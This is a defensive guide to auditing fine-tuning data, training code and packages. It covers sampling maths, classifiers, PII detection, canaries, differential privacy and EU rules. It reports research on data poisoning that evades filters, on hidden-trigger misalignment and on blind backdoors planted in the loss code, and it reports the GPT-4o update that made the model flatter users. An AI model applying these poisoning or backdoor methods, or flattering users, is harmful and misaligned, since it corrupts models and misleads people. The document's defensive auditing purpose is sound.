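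Mixing harmful training examples with harmless ones can hide misalignment without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on sets of recipes in which 10%, 20% or 30% contained a poisonous ingredient. All the poisonous recipes were fish dishes. After training, the models gave no misaligned answers to generic questions, but they did give some when the conversation touched on fish or the sea. These answers were more frequent when the share of poisonous recipes was larger.

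### The inspection in order

Reviewers start by removing duplicates. They find exact copies by standardizing spacing and capitalization and then hashing each row, and near-copies by comparing overlapping runs of words. Duplicates matter because a row that appears a hundred times can change the model a hundred times as often. Paulo and colleagues trained on only the 1% of rows they had ranked as most influential, repeating them about 100 times to match the length of the original training run. Those 59 rows reproduced most of the misalignment that the full set of 5,900 had caused. Reviewers should record how many copies they find before deleting them, and the firm should ask the supplier to explain heavy repetition, such as one conversation appearing 150 times in a batch.

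Next, auditors score every remaining row with a content classifier, a model trained to recognise categories such as violence, fraud or dangerous advice. In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested three moderation tools on 100 answers that people had confirmed as harmful, and the tools flagged only 21%, 17% and 27% of them. GPT-4, prompted with the full usage policy, gave all 100 the highest harmfulness score. Newer classifiers can do much better. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, the open classifier WildGuard gave a bad row a higher score than a good one 99.98% of the time.

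At the 1% false-positive rate assumed earlier, the classifier raises about 200 false flags on the firm's 20,000 rows. A perfectly clean set would also produce about 200 flags, so the count is almost no help in determining whether the data contains harmful examples. Someone has to read the flagged rows to find out, which takes less than three and a half hours at a minute per row.

The third step is to group similar rows and look for groups that don't belong. An embedding model turns each row into a list of numbers, so that rows with similar meaning lie close together, and a clustering program then groups them. Reviewers look for small, tight groups from a single source, many different questions with nearly the same answer, and subjects that a support desk has no reason to discuss. If 200 of the supplier's rows mention the same product code and lead to the same refund page, they may well form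 a group, even if each one is polite and looks helpful. There is no formula for deciding which groups are odd, so this step depends on reviewers who know what customers normally ask.

### How many rows to read

Reviewers then read a random sample, which can turn up problems that nobody thought to search for. The chance of success is easy to calculate. Suppose N rows contain k bad ones, and a reviewer draws n rows at random. There are C(N, n) possible samples, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things out of N. Of these samples, C(N−k, n) consist entirely of good rows. The chance of seeing at least one bad row is therefore

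P = 1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

If a reviewer reads a random sample of n rows from a set of N, and k rows in the set are bad, the chance of seeing at least one bad row is close to 1 − (1 − n/N)^k when k is small compared with N. This is because each bad row has a chance of about 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample. For a 95% chance of seeing one, the reviewer needs n ≈ N · (1 − 0.05^(1/k)). In a set of 20,000 rows with 10 bad ones, 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.741, so the reviewer must read about 26% of the set, or 5,200 rows. If 200 rows are bad, reading about 300 is enough.

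| Bad rows | Rows to read if they could be anywhere in the 20,000 | Rows to read if they are all among the supplier's 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,000 | 2,850 |
| 10 | 5,200 | 780 |
| 20 | 2,800 | 420 |
| 50 | 1,160 | 175 |
| 100 | 590 | 90 |
| 200 | 300 | 45 |

At a minute per row, 300 rows take five hours to read and 5,200 take about 87. A reviewer who reads 300 rows and finds nothing can be fairly confident that the set has fewer than 200 bad rows. A sample of that size would probably have included some of the 200 altered rows in *Thought-Transfer*, though the reviewer would also have had to recognise them. If there are only 10 bad rows, a sample of 300 has a 14% chance of including at least one.

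The last column shows how the provenance record helps. If the firm trusts its own ticket export and worries mainly about the supplier, it can use all 300 readings on the supplier's rows, which raises the chance of seeing at least one of ten bad rows from 14% to 65%. This doesn't help against an insider who could have put bad rows anywhere.

The formula also holds only if reviewers recognise every bad row they read. If they recognise only half, they have to read about twice as many rows, roughly 600 if the dataset contains 200 bad rows and 10,400 if it contains ten. They may recognise far fewer than half of subtle flaws in code.

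A language model can read all the training examples that human reviewers don't. In the audits by Egler and colleagues, copies of one model each summarised a chunk of the dataset, and another model combined their summaries into one. At a false-positive rate of 1%, an auditing agent that could view individual rows of the dataset and query the models caught 20.3% of harmful training jobs without the summary and 43.7% with it.

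But in the same experiment, adding the summary lowered detection from 47.7% to 4.2% when the agent could also run safety tests adapted to the suspected attack. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the two versions performed almost the same, with 57.6% and 59.5%. Since the 1% rate depends on a single false alarm, we can't say how much the summaries help. A summary of 20,000 rows can also easily leave out ten strange ones. It makes sense to ask the model for the row numbers of anything unusual in each chunk, so that a person can look them up.

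### Ranking rows by their likely effect

A classifier judges how bad a row looks. Some newer methods estimate how much the row would change the model, and reviewers could use the ranking to decide what to read first. One group of methods uses gradients. The gradient of a row is the direction in which training on that row pushes the weights. Paulo and colleagues used it as follows:

1. They trained a model on the full dataset.
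2. They asked it 44 test questions ten times each, and another model scored the answers from misaligned to aligned.
3. They computed the gradient g that would make the misaligned answers more likely and the aligned ones less likely.
4. They computed the gradient gᵢ of every training row and ranked the rows by cosine similarity, (g · gᵢ) / (‖g‖ ‖gᵢ‖), which is highest when the two point the same way.

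They also tried EK-FAC, a version that requires more computation and accounts for how the loss curves around the trained weights. It did only slightly better.

To test the ranking, they removed rows and retrained the model, with 12 runs per experiment. Training on the full set of bad career advice gave a misalignment rate of about 45%. Removing a random fifth of the rows barely changed the rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful did not change it significantly.

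A firm that deleted 1,180 rows on this basis would still have a badly misaligned model, so the method is weak for cleaning a dataset. However, its ranking does reflect how much rows contribute to misalignment. Training on only the top tenth of the ranking gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the bottom tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower. In the set with half good and half bad advice, filtering with WildGuard changed the misalignment rate about as much as filtering with EK-FAC did, so a simple classifier like WildGuard is enough when bad rows are easy to recognize from their text.

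Gradient ranking also requires the firm to train the model first and then compute a gradient for each of the 20,000 rows, which takes roughly as much computation as another epoch of training, or more. It needs the model's weights, so a customer of a hosted fine-tuning service can't do it. Scores computed on one model also worked less well for filtering another model's data. The most serious limitation for a security audit is that the test questions in step 2 have to bring out the bad behaviour. If the behaviour appears only after an unknown trigger, there are no bad answers to trace back to the rows.

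A second group of methods looks at activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads. Researchers can find a direction v for a trait such as malice by averaging the activations on malicious answers and subtracting the average on ordinary ones. They can then score a training row by how far its answer lies along that direction compared with the answer the model would have given by itself:

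scoreᵢ = v · (h(training answer) − h(model's own answer))

where h is the average activation over an answer. This needs no gradients and no trained model, although the untuned model has to write its own answer to every prompt.

There is good evidence that such directions matter during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that, in experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, blocking a small set of these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to the untuned model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. These experiments changed the model's activations, not the dataset, so they didn't test how well the score would sort the firm's rows. The score also covers only the traits someone chose to measure. For example, a row that teaches the assistant a fraudulent refund address may not look malicious in the activations.

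### When every row passes

The main limit of inspection is that a dataset can be harmful even when every row is acceptable. The harm may come from a pattern across many rows, or from what the dataset leaves out. For example, a support dataset might contain 20,000 examples of an assistant doing what the customer asks and hardly any of it declining, which may teach the model to comply even when it should decline.

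Fine-tuning on ordinary public data can make a model more harmful. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo for one epoch on Alpaca, a popular set of everyday instructions, and its harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. With Dolly, a similar dataset, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9%. They suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with it. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) proposes a safety-risk score for each row, partly because harmless-looking samples like these can evade toxicity filters. Attackers can also evade filters deliberately. Qi and colleagues used ten rows that none of their moderation tools flagged, and training on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. In subliminal learning, the rows may contain nothing that an inspection could detect. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through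 hidden signals in data* reports that misalignment passed between models through number sequences, even after a filter had removed numbers with ominous associations.

Reviewers can catch some harmful training data by measuring the whole set, for example the share of answers that are refusals, the share that begin with the same words, and how both shares differ between data sources. Even if these figures look normal, the set may still be harmful, so the firm then has to test the fine-tuned model.

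### Rejecting good rows by mistake

An inspection can also make the model less safe by removing too much data. The clearest case is refusal-training data, in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines. A classifier that looks only at the question will flag nearly every such row. Yet when Qi and colleagues added 100 refusal examples to their 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. Adding 250 refusals to the Alpaca dataset lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%. Neither mixture restored the original level of safety, but deleting the refusals would have removed much of the protection.

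Medical and security rows have a similar problem. Suppose 300 of the cleaning products firm's conversations are about accidents, such as a child swallowing a dishwasher tablet. These rows mention poisoning and children, so false flags will probably concentrate on them. If 100 of the 200 false flags fall there, a script that deletes every flagged row will remove a third of the examples for the situation where a wrong answer is most dangerous. A company training a model to teach secure programming could lose its whole dataset this way, even though Betley and colleagues found that the same insecure code did not cause similar misalignment when it appeared in teaching examples.

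A person who can see the question, the answer and the source should review each flagged row and record the reason for keeping or removing it. The firm should also run the classifier on known good examples of medical, security and refusal rows, because its false-positive rate may be 1% overall but much higher for these groups.

Such rows need inspection even when they were included with good intentions. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make models better at resisting harmful prompts in several languages, but the attempt made them less safe. The paper suggests several causes, including the use of "boundary" examples, which are technically safe but close to harmful subjects. Reviewers who keep the firm's accident and refusal rows should mark them in the dataset. If the tuned model is less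 safe than its base, the firm can then train once without them and compare.

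## Scanning for personal data and secrets

The accident conversations that reviewers keep for safety reasons may contain a parent's phone number, a home address or details of a child's health. A model trained on them can repeat those details to a stranger. The firm must therefore scan all 20,000 rows for personal data and secrets such as passwords and access keys. Like the inspection for harmful content, this scan must happen before the firm signs the dataset's hash.

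Support logs and emails are full of personal details because people have to give them to get help. A customer gives her name, address and account number to identify herself, and her email signature repeats her phone number in every message. A business customer may paste an error log containing a working access key. If the scan finds a live key, the firm should ask the customer to revoke it, because the key would still work in any other copy of the log after the row is deleted.

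### How the detectors work

The simplest detectors look for patterns. An email address has an @ sign and a domain, and many access keys start with a fixed prefix. For some numbers, a checksum test can rule out many lookalikes. Payment cards use the Luhn test, which goes from right to left, doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10. A random 16-digit order number still passes one time in ten, so the detector should also check the surrounding words.

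Names and addresses rarely follow a fixed pattern, so the firm needs a trained entity recogniser to find them. This is a model that labels each word as part of a name, an address or another type of entity, or as none of these. Microsoft Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, combines pattern matching with such recognisers. GLiNER2, a newer open model, lets the user list the types of information to look for.

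A large language model can also find personal details when prompted to list them. But *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026) points out that sending confidential text to a hosted model exposes it to the provider. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, released in April 2026, avoids this because it can run on a laptop. OpenAI made it by turning a small text-generating model into one that assigns each token to one of eight categories or to none. The categories are names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets. The firm should check where it downloads the filter, since The Hacker News (2026) reported a malicious copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

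Health isn't one of the filter's eight categories, so the filter may mask the phone number in an accident report but leave "my son has epilepsy" in place. To find health facts, the firm needs a separate classifier or a language model that runs on its own machines.

### How accurate they are

*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's own tests of the filter on several datasets. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026), a university study, compares the filter with Presidio and other tools. Graehl, of the translation company RWS, compared several published tools with his own new detector. The table gives precision (P), recall (R) and F1, which combines the two as 2PR/(P + R). A dash means the source gives a number only for F1.

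| Text | Tested by | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic personal data, six languages | de Bourcy and colleagues | Privacy Filter | 94.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| Sample of the same collection | Uppala | Privacy Filter | 86.2% | 84.9% | 85.5% |
| Sample of the same collection | Uppala | Presidio | – | – | 43.1% |
| Customer support, English | Uppala | Privacy Filter | 46.2% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
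| Customer support, English | Uppala | Presidio | – | – | 43.0% |
| Customer support, Spanish | Uppala | Privacy Filter | 53.8% | 80.5% | 64.5% |
| Customer support, Spanish | Uppala | Presidio | – | – | 36.6% |
| Secrets in program code | de Bourcy and colleagues | Privacy Filter | 74.7% | 96.5% | 84.2% |
| Human-labelled text, seven languages | Graehl | GLiNER2 | – | – | 69.1% |
| Human-labelled text, seven languages | Graehl | Presidio | – | – | 61.4% |
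| Human-labelled text, seven languages | Graehl | Privacy Filter, multilingual variant | – | – | 37.0% |

The first two rows differ partly because the filter was scored differently. De Bourcy and colleagues counted tokens, whereas Uppala required the filter to find the exact start and end of each item. If the filter masks a street but leaves the postcode, it gets credit for most of the address under token counting and none under exact matching. Exact matching therefore understates how much text the filter masks, although a leftover postcode can still help to identify someone.

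Accuracy also varies by type of data. On English support text, Uppala measured an F1 of 97.5% for email addresses and 92.0% for phone numbers, but only 39.4% for names and 30.4% for street addresses. Context matters too. De Bourcy and colleagues found that the filter caught 91.9% of phone numbers that followed a phrase like "my home landline number", but only 31.8% of those that stood alone. For secrets, recall fell from 70.8% to 36.1% without such a clue. The exact values are uncertain because the model card gives two overall recall figures, 86.3% and 95.6%, for what appear to be the same 1,181 English examples with a clue in front, but the drop is large enough to matter in practice. Customers often answer "What's your number?" with only digits, so the firm should run the filter on whole conversations rather than single messages.

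In the OpenAI team's tests on synthetic text, the filter's recall ranged from 93.1% in Portuguese to 80.1% in Hausa, with Russian at 89.0%. Uppala reports F1 scores for names of only 2.7% in Ukrainian and 3.8% in Persian. Those low scores may partly reflect the test's encyclopedic text, which probably names many public figures, while the filter's name category covers only private people.

Uppala found that Privacy Filter outperformed Presidio on support text in all four languages where both were tested, but Graehl found that Presidio did much better than a multilingual version of the filter. Graehl also scored the tools on removing organisations and general locations, which Privacy Filter leaves alone by design. The firm mainly wants to protect individual customers, so Uppala's support data are closer to its case. Graehl's own detector scored 88.2% on the human-labelled text, but its training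 data included similar human-labelled collections, which raised its score on these tests by ten points. Graehl published the training recipe but not the finished model.

A firm can improve a detector by training it on the firm's own labelled examples. In one test by de Bourcy and colleagues, Privacy Filter had 41.4% precision and 79.5% recall on synthetic legal and medical questions. After training on a tenth of the available examples, it reached 96.3% precision and 96.0% recall.

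### What a good detector leaves behind

Suppose the 20,000 rows contain 4,000 mentions of personal data. A detector with 95% recall would leave 200 of them in the dataset. With the 84.1% recall measured on English support text, it would leave 636, some of them partly masked. With the 46.2% precision from the same test, it would also mark about 3,900 pieces of text wrongly or with the wrong boundaries.

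The missed mentions are mostly the hard ones, such as unusual names and numbers without an explanation, so running the same detector again won't find them. Repeated mentions also raise the risk that the detector misses at least one. If a customer gives her phone number five times and the detector's misses are independent, the chance that it catches all five is only 0.95⁵, or 77%. The firm can reduce this risk with a simple search of the whole dataset for exact copies of every string the detector has found.

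The firm can estimate recall on its own data by having people mark every personal detail in a random sample and counting how many the detector finds. With 400 marked mentions, a measured recall of 95% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. Human labels aren't perfect either. According to Graehl, people who annotated the same court cases agreed with an F1 of only 82.6% on which words to mark and what type to give them.

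### Deleting, masking or replacing

Deleting a whole row removes all the personal data in it, including details that no detector recognised. But if the firm deleted every row with a personal detail, it could lose most of its training conversations about deliveries and refunds, where customers have to identify themselves. Deleting only the detail leaves broken sentences, and the assistant may learn to write them.

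Masking replaces a personal detail with a label such as [NAME]. The sentence stays readable, but the model may learn to greet customers as "[NAME]". If two people in a conversation both become [NAME], the model can't distinguish the buyer from the recipient. Any name the detector missed also stands out among the labels.

Consistent replacement gives each person an invented name and number and uses them throughout the conversation. This preserves the relationships between people and makes any real details that the scan missed harder to distinguish from the invented ones. The invented phone numbers must not belong to real people. The firm should give the same customer a different invented name in each conversation. Otherwise, someone could link all her conversations and work out who she is from the combined details. If the firm keeps a table that maps invented names to real ones, anyone who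 obtains the table can reverse the replacement.

None of these methods removes identifying circumstances. A story about the only pharmacist in a named village points to one person even without a name. Masking too much is also harmful, and Graehl warns that people may misread heavily redacted records. The three detector evaluations above score the marked text but don't measure how well a model performs after training on it. The firm can test this by training small versions of the model, some on masked data and some on data with replacements, and comparing their answers.

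### Testing the trained model for leaks

Since some personal data will get through, the firm also has to test whether the trained model reveals it. One method is to plant canaries, unique invented strings that the model could only have learned from the training data. For example, the firm could use the sentence "The locker code for Orla Venn is 483920", with six randomly chosen digits. The test has four steps:

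1. Add the sentence to the training data a chosen number of times.
2. Train the model.
3. Compute the probability that the model gives to the sentence with each of the 1,000,000 possible codes.
4. Sort the codes from most to least likely and find the rank of the planted one.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced a measure for this in 2019, called exposure:

exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

Here |R| is the number of possible codes. With 1,000,000 possible codes, log₂|R| is 19.9, so a planted code that ranks first has an exposure of 19.9 bits. At rank 1,000 its exposure is about 10 bits, and at rank 500,000 it is 1 bit. As with the hidden marks in documents, a model that has learned nothing about the planted code ranks it at random, so the code has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking 1,000 or better.

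The firm should plant several canaries, some once and others 3, 10 or 30 times, to see how many repetitions the model needs to memorise one. A high exposure means that the model assigns the right code a higher probability than nearly all the wrong ones, which an attacker could exploit even if the assistant never reveals the code in an ordinary chat. The test needs token probabilities, so a customer of a hosted service may be unable to run it.

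Extraction attempts test for leaks more directly, by trying to make the model produce real details. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes a simple version. It fine-tuned two small models with LoRA on emails from the energy company Enron, then gave each model the text before a phone number. The attack succeeded if the model continued with exactly the right digits.

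That experiment used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so asking once in this way can miss a leak. If the model produces a customer's number in one out of 1,000 random samples, greedy decoding may never show it, while an attacker who draws 1,000 samples has a 63% chance of seeing it. Unlike the attacker, the firm can search the outputs for every personal detail in its original, unmasked export. It should also run the same prompts on the base model, which may already produce details that are public.

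If the firm tests a random 1,000 of the 4,000 details and extracts none, as many as 0.3% of the details (12 of the 4,000) could still be extractable, at 95% confidence. Membership tests for whole documents, covered under provenance, can add evidence but don't show that an attacker can recover a phone number.

### What makes a model memorise

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models reproduced duplicated text much more often than unique text. Larger models memorised more, and so did models prompted with a longer piece of the original text.

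Over three epochs, a model trains 21 times on a phone number that appears in seven of the firm's rows, and would train 6,000 times on a support agent's email signature that appears in 2,000 tickets. Removing duplicate rows doesn't remove the repeated signatures, because the rest of each row is different. The firm should therefore list the personal details that occur most often and remove those first.

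Evidence is mixed on whether adapters such as LoRA reduce memorisation. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on GPT-2 and Llama 3 models and found that LoRA memorised far less, with a measure of copied text close to zero. But *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports that LoRA did not prevent memorisation on the Names2IDs dataset. After 20 epochs, attempts to extract personal data gave similar results with and without LoRA. In the same paper's canary tests, more repetitions led to more memorisation for nearly every training method.

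One of the two papers measured how similar the generated text was to the original, whereas the other measured how much of a personal detail an attack could recover. A leaked ID number is a small part of a passage, so leaking it may barely change a similarity score. Twenty epochs is also far more than the firm's three. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) found that memorisation increased with the adapter's LoRA rank and then levelled off. The firm can't assume that its rank-16 adapter is safe, and its own canaries are a better guide than either paper.

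### Limiting leaks with differential privacy

Canaries and extraction attempts test for particular attacks. Differential privacy limits what any attack can reveal about a single row. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one row, and a training procedure M that includes random noise. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

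and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A small ε means that adding or removing the row hardly changes which model comes out. The term δ is a small allowance for rare exceptions. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain conversation is in the data. If we ignore δ, seeing the model can raise this to at most 73% when ε = 1, but to 99.97% when ε = 8. A firm that advertises differential privacy without giving ε has therefore told its customers very little.

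Differentially private training computes the gradient of each row separately, shrinks any gradient above a fixed length, and adds random noise to the total before updating the weights. Shrinking the gradients limits how much one row can affect the model, and the noise hides the remaining effect.

A differential privacy guarantee normally covers one row, not one person. For a customer with seven rows, a budget of ε = 1 becomes ε = 7, and the factor e^ε rises from 2.7 to about 1,100. The firm can avoid this by grouping rows by customer and limiting each group's effect.

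The noise makes the model less accurate. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021), Yu, Naik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model was right 87.8% of the time with ε = 6.7 and 90.2% without privacy protection. It is old and only classified sentences, so the loss of accuracy could be quite different for an assistant that writes whole replies. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* proposes smoothing the tuned model's probabilities instead. In five of six canary settings, the results stayed within two standard deviations of those for random canaries.

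### When European regulators consider a model anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data but not to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the national privacy regulators, concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that regulators can't assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must decide case by case.

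The opinion requires that the likelihood of extracting training data about a person directly from the model be insignificant, and that the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, also be insignificant. Both conditions apply to "any data subject", so a low average leak rate isn't enough if one customer's number is easy to obtain. Regulators should consider all the means that the firm or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A public adapter may therefore need stricter tests than one that only employees can access.

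The EDPB expects evidence from every stage of the work. The firm should be able to show how it chose its sources, what personal data it filtered out and whether it used methods such as differential privacy. It should also record who tested the model, when and how, and the results for attacks such as membership inference and the extraction of training text. The opinion states that a successful test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. It also mentions the ratio of training data to parameters, which in the firm's run would be one row to about 2,100 trainable weights. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the protection was effective, it may find that the firm has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

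In July 2026 the EDPB adopted draft guidance on anonymous data in general, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data are safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about them or infer new facts about them. Data that fail any of these tests need further analysis. A second EDPB draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), would matter if the firm's supplier had collected its rows from websites. It recommends pattern-based filters and, where feasible, synthetic or pseudonymised data in place of real data.

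Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. If the firm replaces the names and keeps the table of real ones, an independent research institute that receives only the altered conversations may be able to treat them as anonymous. A training provider working on the firm's instructions can't, because the draft requires the data to be assessed from the firm's point of view. According to Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* (2026), the European Commission had proposed adding a test that depends on the organisation to the GDPR itself, but EU governments reportedly dropped it from their compromise text. The consultation on the draft runs until 30 October 2026, so the details may still change (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026).

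## Reviewing training code, settings and software packages

Reviewers read the training script, its settings and the list of software packages it depends on before the run starts. Cleaning the 20,000 rows doesn't help if the script loads a different file, trains the model on the wrong half of each conversation, or rewards answers it should discourage.

Faulty training code usually runs to the end. For example, a training run with a minus sign in the wrong place still completes all its steps and saves a file of the expected size. Reviewers therefore can't rely on error messages to find bugs.

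### What the reviewer reads

| Part of the code | What the reviewer checks | A fault this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Data loading | Path, hash and row count of the file that the script opens | Last year's export in place of the approved file |
| Filtering | How many rows each filter drops, and which ones | A length limit that cuts off the long accident conversations |
| Loss mask | Which tokens count towards the loss | Training on the customers' complaints |
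| Loss or reward function | The sign and weight of each term | A reward for the worst answers |
| Learning rate, epochs, adapter settings | Each value against the last approved run | A learning rate left over from full fine-tuning |
| Chat template | The exact text the model reads, in training and in service | Different markers in training and in service |
| Evaluation and saving | Which rows the script tests on, and which checkpoint it keeps | Test rows that also appear in the training data |
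| Differences | Every changed line and package since the last approved version | A change that nobody asked for |

The loss mask is easy to get wrong and hard to check by reading code. For a conversation of several hundred tokens, the loss is

loss = −Σ mₜ · log p(tokenₜ | preceding tokens) / Σ mₜ

where mₜ is 1 for a token the model should learn to write and 0 for every other token. Suppose the customer's messages take up 300 tokens and the assistant's replies 100. With the right mask, the loss depends on the 100 reply tokens. If every mₜ is 1, three-quarters of the tokens in the loss come from the customer. If someone swaps the ones and zeros, the model learns only to complain. The loss would probably fall during training in all three cases.

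A reviewer can catch this in a minute by printing a few examples with the chat template applied and the tokens that count toward the loss highlighted. The printout also shows whether an end marker is missing or a system prompt appears twice.

Reviewers should compare the complete list of settings the program ends up using, including defaults, with those of the last approved version, because reading only the changed lines can miss some effects. In the adapter formula, the factor α/r scales the added weights. If an engineer doubles the rank r from 16 to 32 and leaves α at 32, the factor drops from 2 to 1, so changing one number alters both the adapter's size and its scale. A package update can also change a default value without changing any line of the firm's own script.

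### A flipped sign and an added reward

Some fine-tuning uses a reward instead of example answers. A program scores the answers that the model writes, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 this way with the reward

R = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here r(x, y) is the predicted human rating of answer y to prompt x, π is the probability the model being trained gives to the answer, and ρ is the probability the original model gives to it. The second term, weighted by β, penalizes drift from the original model, and this keeps the text fluent.

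During a tidying-up of the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so training still held the model close to natural language. In effect, it maximised

−r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

and looked for the worst-rated text that still read like English. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep while it trained and noticed only when the run had finished.

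A short test before training would have caught the sign error. The reviewer takes a few pairs of answers in which one is clearly better, such as a correct reply and an insult, and runs them through the code that training will use. If the reply should score 2 and the insult −3, the faulty code gives −2 and 3, and the test fails within seconds. A chart of the reward during training would have been misleading, because it would plot the reward with the same wrong sign and the line would go up. Reading ten sampled answers every hundred steps would also have revealed the error.

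Adding a reward can cause problems even when the code works as intended. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Results from the standard tests and a user trial were good, and although some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, no pre-release test measured flattery.

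A comparison with the last approved version would have shown the new reward term, but not the weakening of the old one, whose own line of code needn't have changed. The reviewer could have caught the problem by asking which test would detect a bad side effect of the new term. If no such test exists, the reviewer should hold the change until somebody has written one.

### Sabotage through the code

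Someone who can edit the loss computation can plant a backdoor without touching the dataset. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) demonstrated this in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*. They call the attack blind because the attacker writes the code in advance and never sees the training data or the finished model. Ordinary training minimises the loss ℓ(x, y) on each batch. The altered code makes a second copy of the batch in memory, adds the trigger to the inputs, replaces the answers with the ones the attacker wants, and minimises a weighted sum:

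loss = α₀ · ℓ(x, y) + α₁ · ℓ(x*, y*)

The starred batch exists only while the program is running. The file on disk stays clean, so its hash matches the signed root and the reviewers who read all 20,000 rows find nothing. The first term preserves the model's performance on its normal task, so quality tests look normal too. Most of the experiments used image models, though one used a film-review classifier. To find such code, a reviewer has to trace the batch from the loader to the loss and question any step that changes it. This code can also be in an installed package, which a review of the firm's own script would miss.

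The best-known accusation of sabotage inside an AI company concerns ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In October 2024 the company confirmed it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said its commercial products were unaffected and that online claims of damage to 8,000 processors and losses of tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. In November 2024 Reuters, citing a Chinese legal newspaper, reported that ByteDance had sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

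The dismissal is confirmed, but the malicious interference is the company's allegation, and the case involves no known backdoor. An insider who wants only to waste a team's time can make small changes that worsen results or cause runs to fail at random, and the team may spend weeks looking for an honest mistake. The usual protection is to prevent anyone from merging a change alone or starting an approved run from a personal copy of the code.

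### Pinning packages and containers

The firm can read its own script in an afternoon, but not the thousands of packages the script depends on. For those, the firm mostly has to control which versions it installs and when.

Pinning means specifying an exact version for every package, including the packages that other packages need. Without pins, the installer may install the newest release, which in March 2026 could have been one of the malicious LiteLLM versions. A version number doesn't verify a file's contents, so the firm should also record the hash of each package file and set the installer to reject any file that doesn't match.

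A container image is a packaged copy of a whole software environment. Reviewers should approve it by its digest, which is a hash of its contents, because a tag such as "latest" or "2.1" can later point to a different image. If the training machine starts the container by the approved digest, it runs the same software the reviewer approved.

Pinning also preserves old flaws. A firm that pinned a vulnerable package in January will still have it in June unless someone checks the pinned versions against published security notices and updates any that are affected. The firm should review each update like any other change. If a release fixes nothing urgent, waiting a week or two before adopting it gives other people time to discover whether it is malicious.

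### Models that bring their own Python

Some models need code that the standard libraries don't include, for instance because they track word positions in a new way, so their publishers ship Python files with the weights. In transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models, these files run only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. They then have the same access to the machine as any other program the user starts.

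In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) counted the repositories containing custom loading code on five model-sharing sites. Hugging Face had 36,697 among its 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%), and the four smaller sites brought the total to 46,097. A firm can therefore usually find a base model that needs no outside code, and it should ask whether another model would do when someone requests permission to run such code.

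If the firm does need such a model, someone has to read its code. Siddiq and colleagues traced which Python files could run during loading and found 67,009 of 128,487, so a reviewer may be able to skip about half. But Python programs can choose what to import while they run, so this kind of trace can miss some files.

Many developers don't know what they are agreeing to. In about 600 online discussions, Siddiq and colleagues found that some users thought the setting only allowed descriptive data to be loaded, while others confused it with pinning a version. None of the five sites ran custom code in a comprehensive sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a program can do. Hugging Face's verified badge confirms an organisation's identity but doesn't mean that anyone has audited its code.

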